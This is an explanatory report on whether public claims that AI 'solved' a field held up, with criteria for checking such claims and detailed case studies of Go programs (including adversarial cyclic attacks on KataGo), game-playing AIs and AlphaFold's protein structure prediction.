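# Announcements that AI had solved a field: what held up and what did not

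## What it means to say that AI has solved a field, and how to check the claim later

Since about 2011, companies and researchers have repeatedly announced that artificial intelligence (AI) had solved some field or beaten its human experts. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) described a program for predicting protein shapes as the solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology, and biologists now routinely use the program's predictions. Some years earlier, IBM had promoted Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, just as confidently, but it later discontinued the program (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*, 2024).

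In this report, an "announcement" is the public claim as worded in a press release, paper title, talk or post. The "tested result" behind it is what the experiment measured, on which cases and against whom. An announcement is an "overclaim" if it asserts or plainly implies more than the tested result supports.

Such claims are nearly as old as AI itself. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had machines that think, learn and create. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed text of the talk, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The chess victory came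 in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) treats the predictions as underestimates of difficulty more than as plain errors. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their originals and found that later writers exaggerate some of them. Minsky denied making the most notorious one, a 1970 magazine quotation predicting human-level machines in three to eight years. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms". A claim that AI has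 solved a field needs an equally careful statement of what "solved" means.

### Five senses of "solved"

The strictest sense of "solved" comes from game theory, where solving a game means proving how it ends if neither side makes a mistake. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) sets out three grades. An ultra-weak solution establishes the outcome from the opening position, possibly by a proof that yields no moves. A weak solution, which checkers has, adds a strategy that secures that outcome from the start. A strong solution gives such a strategy for every position that can arise, so a program can play perfectly even after a mistake. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computational proof that Othello, which has about 10^28 possible positions, ends in a draw under perfect play. Nobody has a proof of this kind for chess, or for Go on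 the full-size board, although programs have outplayed the best humans at both for years.

Outside games there is often nothing to prove, and "solved" tends to mean a score above some threshold. CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years, grades predictions from 0 to 100. Its co-founder John Moult told DeepMind that people in the field informally consider a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory methods. AlphaFold's median was 92.4. Such a threshold is a convention, and many proteins could still score below it even when the median is above it.

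Outperforming human experts is a separate claim, and it depends on how "better" is measured. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) argues that evaluators have to decide this before they run the system. Its tests use the measures each scientific community already uses to compare published methods. They place every score between a floor, which a submission with no knowledge of the subject reaches, and a ceiling set by reproducing a published method. On seven of twelve tasks, at least one model's mean score passed the expert mark, but winning tasks did not always mean leading a whole domain.

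The last two senses concern work. A task no longer needs people when someone can hand all of it to AI, including the awkward cases and the checking. A profession still needs people until AI can take over every task in it and the responsibility for the outcome. In 1960, Simon famously predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser restores the rest of the passage, in which Simon made a separate forecast about employment. He expected people to keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, including some manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face.

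An invented example shows how easily people can mistake a claim in one of these senses for a claim in another. A company tests a program that names mushrooms from photographs. The program gets 94% of 1,000 pictures right, while three mycologists who see the same pictures average 89%. The company announces that AI now identifies mushrooms better than experts do, which is true for those photographs. A town council reads the news and wonders why it still pays an inspector to check foragers' baskets at the Saturday market. The inspector turns each mushroom over, smells it, cuts the stem, asks where it grew and throws away anything doubtful. The council pays her to prevent fatal poisonings, and the company never tested whether its program could do that. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes the same mistake in research, where people take progress on one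 task, such as classifying images, for progress on another, such as predicting social outcomes.

### The vocabulary of testing

The thousand photographs and their scoring rule make up a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test cases that people use to compare systems. A well-known benchmark for AI systems that write code is SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects.

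A benchmark score means little without a baseline, the existing method or group of people the new system is compared with. The three mycologists were a weak baseline, because they normally hold the mushroom in their hands. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common weak baselines are in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow more quickly. They found 82 articles that compared speed with a standard numerical method, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of the 76, or 79%, the comparison broke at least one of two rules. The first rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Standard methods can trade accuracy for speed, so a rough solver will almost always be faster than an exact one, even when both use the same method. The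 second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method beat the machine-learning one in seven.

Data leakage, or contamination, is a different fault, in which test answers, or information that gives them away, reach the system before the test. If the mushroom company photographed each specimen several times and put some of the pictures in the training data and others in the test, the program could score well by recognising individual mushrooms. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) points to a milder version, in which researchers reuse one test set so often that their models come to fit its peculiarities.

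Leakage and faulty tests both made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which it compared to giving students the exam questions and solutions beforehand, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct work. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so many of the models' remaining failures may have been due to faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

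A blind test guards against leakage because someone else holds the answers and the contestants do not know them. CASP's organisers, for example, pick proteins whose structures laboratories have only just determined or are still determining, and nobody publishes the structures in advance. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, which have no known answers to leak. The best system tested, GPT-6-Astra, had a mean solve rate of 14.0%, against 5.5 to 6.7% for the full-size open models. That is hardly a poor mark on problems that specialists had failed to solve. A drawback of the method is that someone must judge each proposed solution afresh, so Li and colleagues chose problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check.

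Even a clean test may use data from the same source as the training data. External validation means testing a system on data from places or times not used to build it, such as mushrooms from another country in a wetter autumn. It can reveal distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build a system and those it is later used on. The cause of the shift may be unrelated to the software. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports that Watson for Oncology's agreement with South Korean doctors on metastatic bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after reimbursement rules changed in favour of newer drugs, because the program still recommended the older treatments.

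All of these tests measure a system's answers. The council wants fewer poisonings, and that also depends on whether inspectors ignore good advice, follow bad advice or already knew the answer. Comparing towns that bought the program with towns that did not would not show whether the program prevents poisonings, since the towns with the best inspectors might also be the first to buy it. A randomised trial assigns the system at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start, and then compares what happens to people in each.

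Some developers think this is too much to ask. In Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, asks whether anyone has ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The analogy works for effects as large and obvious as a parachute's, but treatment advice is different. Doctors already have treatments that work to some degree, and patients differ widely, so no one could see an improvement of a few percentage points in survival without a comparison group. A better objection is that trials are so slow that the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the results come out.

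### Four checks

These distinctions yield four checks, which apply to every case in the same form.

1. Outsiders reproduce the result. People independent of the original team rerun the system or rebuild the method and get roughly the same figures. Releasing the code makes this easier but does not count as a pass.
2. The result holds on new cases that others chose. Blind tests and external validation both belong here. The choice has to lie with others because developers can, quite honestly, end up with cases that suit their system.
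3. Specialists rely on it in ordinary work. A pilot project or a signed contract is not enough; the people who do the job must use the system when nobody is studying them.
4. The effect that the announcement promised is there to see. If a company promised fewer deaths, somebody must have counted deaths. A modest announcement can therefore pass easily where a grander one about the same system fails, which is fair, since the check concerns the claim.

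Passing one check does not imply passing another. Specialists may rely on a system for years before anyone measures whether it helps, and a result may be reproducible but useless. Each case ends with a list of the checks passed and the date of that judgement, because judgements go out of date. No computer was chess champion in 1967, for example, but by 1997 one had beaten Kasparov. A check that nobody has yet attempted counts as not passed, even though the system might pass it.

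### The nine cases

The cases are Go and other games, protein structure, weather forecasting, new materials, chip layout, mathematics, radiology, treatment advice together with hospital alerts, and diagnosis by language models. Each is famous and has a dated announcement and enough later evidence to judge it by, though the announcements of 2025 have had much less time than the older ones. The date matters when checking a claim. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, in the exchange that Muehlhauser reprints, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The same standard applies to people who dismissed AI. If they said a machine would not do something by a certain time and it did, their prediction failed.

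Nine cases chosen like this cannot give a base rate, the share of all such announcements that hold up. Famous cases tend to be triumphs or scandals, not systems that worked moderately well or that everyone forgot. Muehlhauser had a similar problem with old forecasts about AI. Some 70% of the 65 in one collection came from three groups of people, and many were probably included because they were easy to find. A rate requires a systematic search like that of McGreivy and Hakim, who tried to find every article that met fixed criteria. Even their 79% applies only to claims of speed in one branch of physics. It also counts unfair comparisons, including some that the machine-learning method would have won anyway. In three of the ten comparisons they repeated, the stronger baseline did not overtake it.

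## Go and other games: superhuman play and the attacks that beat it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the most successful professionals in the history of the game. Lee expected to win 5-0 or 4-1, but AlphaGo won four of the games. DeepMind had published the program's design that January in the *Nature* paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, which also reported a 5-0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. People had thought such a win was at least ten years away. In *From games to biology and beyond*, the DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) described AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a world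 champion at Go.

A 4-1 score against one opponent is weak evidence of superhuman strength. If two players are equally good, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Later results removed the doubt. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3-0 in 2017. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. If the program were only as good as they were, it would win all 20 about once in a million attempts.

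In the game that Lee won, his unexpected 78th move drew a bad reply from AlphaGo. Hassabis posted that day that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% at move 79 and fell only at move 87.

### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves a strong player would likely choose. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given board position. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

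The search then tries out continuations, adding one new position at a time to a tree. In the form that most later programs use, it follows at each branch the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Early on, the formula favours moves with a high P. As n grows, Q matters more, so the search concentrates on moves that have turned out well. When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it and the program updates the averages along the path. Programmers call each pass a visit. After a fixed number of visits, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

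David Wu, who wrote the open-source program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* why combining networks with search works so well for training. The networks play better with search than without it, so they can improve by learning to predict the moves chosen with search. Better networks then improve the search, and the cycle repeats.

### Superhuman play and proof

None of this proves anything about perfect play, but such a proof exists for checkers. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They built a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the database. The computation began in 1989.

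Poker players hide their cards and have to vary their play unpredictably, so solving poker means bounding how much a strategy can lose on average. Michael Bowling and colleagues (2015) titled their paper *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, but in the text they called this two-player game with fixed bet sizes "essentially weakly solved". The best possible opponent could win an average of just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory opening bet) per hand against their strategy. A person could play against it for a lifetime without showing, with statistical confidence, that it was imperfect.

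In game theory, "exploitability" is the amount that a perfect opponent could gain against a player. It measures worst-case performance, meaning how a system does against the opponent or input that suits it least. AlphaGo's matches measured something closer to average-case performance, meaning how a system does against the opponents or inputs it ordinarily meets. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states.

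Even much smaller boards are too hard to solve. Wu believes the largest board with a full proof is 5x5 or possibly 5x6, and that 7x7 is probably beyond present computers. He spent months training a version of KataGo only for 9x9 and used it to compile a book of openings, in which many side variations still have an estimated win rate of around 70%. In a solved game every position is a definite win, loss or draw, so a 70% estimate means the result is still unknown.

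### Rebuilding AlphaGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but its papers gave others enough detail to rebuild the method. ELF OpenGo was one such program, and volunteers trained another, Leela Zero, on donated computing power. KataGo, released in 2019, beat both after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The AI researcher Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch about fortyfold. Wu says many of the gains were easy. DeepMind had deliberately left Go-specific improvements out of AlphaZero, its general program for Go, chess and shogi, to keep the research simple. For example, each layer of AlphaZero's network combined information only from neighbouring points, and KataGo became much stronger once Wu added a way to combine information from the whole board.

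Wang and colleagues report that professionals and amateurs now use KataGo as a playing partner and to analyse games. An interview Lantz published in *Go Lives* attributes much of KataGo's value for study to its estimates of the score in points. Earlier programs gave only the chance of winning, which is harder to learn from. Players who found KataGo useful have donated computing power to train it.

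### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then found a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited in about three years of this use. They used an adversarial attack, choosing inputs or moves to make a system fail. Their attacker was another program, trained only to beat KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the numbers inside it. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access.

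The attacker began with a random network and played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A normal Go program searches ahead as if its opponent chooses moves the way it does, whereas the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a random player would lose every game to a superhuman one, Wang and colleagues started with early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough, and finally increased how much KataGo searched.

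The first attacker trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues stopped this completely with a hard-coded rule about when KataGo may pass. They then repeated the training and found a more serious attack.

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last such point. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. In the cyclic attack, the attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from the outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*,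 KataGo has many opportunities to rescue the ring but takes none of them. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring. AlphaGo's estimate was also slow to fall in the game it lost to Lee, though the delay was only a few moves.

Wu attributes the errors to rules of thumb that the networks learn, which work for ordinary groups. One rule distinguishes a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the surrounding corner points the opponent controls. It fails when a group forms a loop, which happens so rarely in self-play that the network has few examples to learn from. People can also misjudge these shapes at first, but they usually understand them after a short explanation.

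The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, although each of these figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Extra search probably helped so little because it relies on the same value network, so it inherits the network's error until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture itself.

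The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. This is good evidence that it exploits a particular flaw in KataGo, since a program that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacking program relied on access to KataGo's network, but people could use its technique without that access. Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. However, Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a Go expert, learned the technique by studying the attacker's games. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.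 Other players have since used the technique against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

Go programs are superhuman in ordinary play, where even the best professionals now need a handicap to have a realistic chance. Some people nevertheless concluded that the programs had never been superhuman, and one online post was titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. That conclusion is fair if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat the program.

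### Three attempts at a defence

A novice can learn to avoid the trap. To find out whether KataGo could too, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each improved version (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest defense in December 2022, when they started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further until it won again. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developers added examples of the new attacks to the training in February 2024. Another attacker then beat the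 May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It lost much more often to the last round's attacker, which it had not trained against, and to one from outside the series.

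The third defence used a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to detect when a long chain of stones closes into a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, but the cyclic attack worked on it too. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program trained only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that all the copies evaluate wrongly.

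| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
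| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a compromise between the two designs, a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers, significantly reduced the cyclic attacker's success. Tseng and colleagues point out, however, that the network remained vulnerable.

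The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo, and that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the computing needed to find attacks impractical. Still, the attacker from the last of the nine rounds used only 26% as much computing as its target, and the separate attacker used less than 5%. Once the new attacks had been found, a human expert was able to reproduce several of them by hand, without repeating that computing.

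### Results from 2026

In March 2026 Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a ring can occur with so many other features of a position that training examples will never cover every combination. Later that year KataGo released networks based on transformers. The game-review service AI Sensei adopted them and, in *Transformers are here*, reported significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It is not yet known whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer did not, which is a reason for caution.

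In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost one game to KataGo and then won two. A Korean newspaper ran the story under a headline about a move by Shin that surpassed AI (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). But Shin started each game with two free stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of the deficit even in the games it lost. However, a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety.

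The result was still better than people had expected. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that observers would have counted a single win as a success, since KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Shin avoided fights and held on to his secure territory, which is ordinary Go and unrelated to the cyclic attack. The match suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many had thought, at least at 20 seconds a move.

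### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Two announcements about video games in 2019 depended more heavily on the conditions of play. In April, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2, by 2-0, with both sides choosing from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. In January, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II. These games used one map and one of the three playable races, and AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around. A version that also had to use a camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. By October, AlphaStar was playing all three races on the public server,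 with a camera and limits on its speed, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. The title of DeepMind's paper fairly described this as "Grandmaster level", but AlphaStar still lost games on the server, so it had not beaten the game. People learned more from open play than from the exhibition matches because the opponents were more varied and some of them were looking for weaknesses.

### The four checks

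For AlphaGo and the programs that followed it, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: passed. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo all reached superhuman strength in ordinary play.
2. Holds on new cases: passed for average-case strength, given the results against professionals whom the developers did not train on. Failed for worst-case strength, since new cyclic attacks beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested.
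3. Used by specialists: passed. Professionals train and analyse their games with KataGo.
4. Promised effect seen: passed for the claim that a program could beat the best professionals on a full-size board. "Mastering" Go, if it means leaving no weakness that a person could reliably exploit, has not happened.

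## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold since 2020

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs, for example, work by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. DNA sequencing has made it cheap to find the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that about 130,000 distinct proteins have a public experimental structure, less than 0.1% of the proteins in sequence databases.

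Biologists use "protein folding problem" for two questions, what shape a given chain of amino acids will end up in and how it gets there. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but does not explain how the chain reaches it. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal turned the second question into a famous puzzle in 1969. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Trying them all at 10^13 per second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Real proteins fold far faster than that, so they cannot be searching at random.

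### CASP and its score

CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold famous, began in 1994. The organisers release the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished, and competing groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts they judge, then score every group against the experimental structures using the same measures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls the contest doubly blind because the competitors do not know the structures and the assessors know the groups only by number. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

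The main score is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its true position, using one backbone carbon atom to represent the residue. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes the score as the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If the four percentages are 80, 92, 97 and 99, the GDT is (80 + 92 + 97 + 99) / 4 = 92.

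In that example, a fifth of the residues are more than an ångström out, even though the score is above 90, the usual threshold for matching an experiment. A stricter version of the score uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and the same prediction would get about 80 on it if half the residues were within 0.5 ångströms. Neither version counts side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and line the pockets where drugs bind.

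### The result in 2020

Hill and Stein report that winning groups in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, rarely averaged above 40 on its 100-point accuracy scale up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. On the most difficult proteins in 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 87, 25 points above the next best predictions.

CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's prediction is above the average for that target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold2's total z-score as 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, among 146 entries. The runner-up was the group of David Baker, a leading researcher in the field, so the baseline was strong.

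AlphaFold2 won by such a large margin that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set an extra challenge whose answer could not have leaked, because nobody knew it. He chose a membrane protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years. With AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide, the laboratory made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

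DeepMind's press release, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), said that an independent assessment had recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the "grand challenge of protein structure prediction". It added that people often call this the protein folding problem, which conflated Levinthal's question of how proteins fold with the one AlphaFold had answered. It also made a hedged promise that the breakthrough "could significantly accelerate biological research over the long term" and open new possibilities in understanding disease and discovering drugs.

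John Moult said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. Lupas went much further and predicted that it would change medicine, research and bioengineering. The contest results supported Moult's wording well for single proteins, but the contest didn't test any prediction about medicine.

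### How AlphaFold2 uses related sequences

AlphaFold2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms and aligning their sequences. Pairs of positions that vary together across the alignment are likely to be close in space, even when they are far apart along the chain. For example, if residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes residue 12 bulkier may disrupt the fold unless residue 80 becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together as the protein evolves.

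Biologists had used this idea for years before AlphaFold, and Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School was among the pioneers. DeepMind's advance was a neural network that learned from known structures how to turn these clues into a shape. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes its two main parts: the Evoformer, which works out relationships between residues from the alignment, and the structure module, which then places the residues in three dimensions. AlphaFold2 feeds its output back in as input three times, refining the structure on each pass.

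AlphaFold can also copy from the experimental structure of a similar protein, but Hill and Stein note that it does nearly as well without one. Related sequences matter more than these structures, and accuracy drops noticeably when there are fewer than about 30 of them. This explains much of the pattern in AlphaFold's later failures. Viral proteins often have few known relatives, and a newly evolved contact between two proteins has not had time to leave a trace in their sequences.

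AlphaFold2 gives each residue in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately it has placed that residue relative to its surroundings. Users generally treat scores above 90 as very reliable and disregard the exact positions of residues that score below 50, many of which have no fixed shape in reality. Several studies that Hill and Stein cite found that the score closely matches actual accuracy on structures that were not in AlphaFold2's training data. Because the score measures only local accuracy, both halves of a protein can score highly even when the predicted angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold2 provides a separate estimate for that kind of error.

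### Later tests of accuracy

AlphaFold2's result held up in later CASP rounds, where most of the successful groups built on AlphaFold2. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, describes predicting the folds of single domains (compact units that fold on their own) as "nearly solved". For each target, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that accuracy on single proteins improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024. The best predictions may already match the experimental structures to within experimental uncertainty.

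The experimental structures used to judge predictions can themselves be wrong. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three targets from 2020 for which researchers had data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that studies proteins in solution. AlphaFold2's model fitted the data at least as well as the laboratory's own structure for two of the proteins, and researchers revised one of those two experimental structures after using AlphaFold2's model to reanalyse the data. The laboratory's structure fitted better for the third protein, which was highly mobile.

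AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence is high. Hill and Stein cite a 2024 study by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 predictions with experimental results, including the electron density maps from which crystallographers build their structures. About 10% of the residues that AlphaFold had predicted with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Such errors may not matter to someone who needs only a protein's rough shape, but they can ruin a drug design that depends on the exact shape of one pocket.

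Terwilliger's group also objected that AlphaFold typically predicts a protein in one default state, whereas many proteins change shape as they work. Experimenters can solve the structure with a particular drug or partner attached, or at a particular acidity, and see the shape relevant to their question. Moult told Scientific American in 2026 that predicting these changing states was among "a whole string" of problems not yet fully solved.

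Many proteins also work as parts of larger complexes. CASP recorded a large improvement in predicting these in 2022, when entrants adapted AlphaFold2's method to them. Complexes of antibodies and their targets remained difficult. The body makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection, so an antibody and its target have no long shared evolutionary history for an alignment to reveal. CASP (2026) calls these complexes a major failure area for current deep learning methods, though it notes two promising approaches. It also reports that predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy in 2024, especially where nobody had solved the structure of a similar complex before.

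### AlphaFold3, its successors and CASP17

In 2024, DeepMind released AlphaFold3, which extended the system to DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Outside groups soon built their own versions, including Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3 (Tamarind Bio, *Structure Prediction*). ESMFold2 followed in 2026 with an open atlas of predictions. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that the atlas greatly enlarges the known protein universe.

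The commercial interest lies in drug binding. Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. The company was testing its own product, and doubling a low score may still leave many failures. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that in August the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, together with an open model. These structures are better material for an independent test.

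The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 round, chose its categories to focus on the weak areas: immune complexes, small molecules, RNA, proteins with several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few relatives. By the middle of the season, 269 groups had registered. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from their candidate structures.

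Those are rankings, and a group can come first in a category where every entrant did badly. The accuracy scores and the assessors' judgement of them are better evidence of whether predictions of immune complexes still fail.

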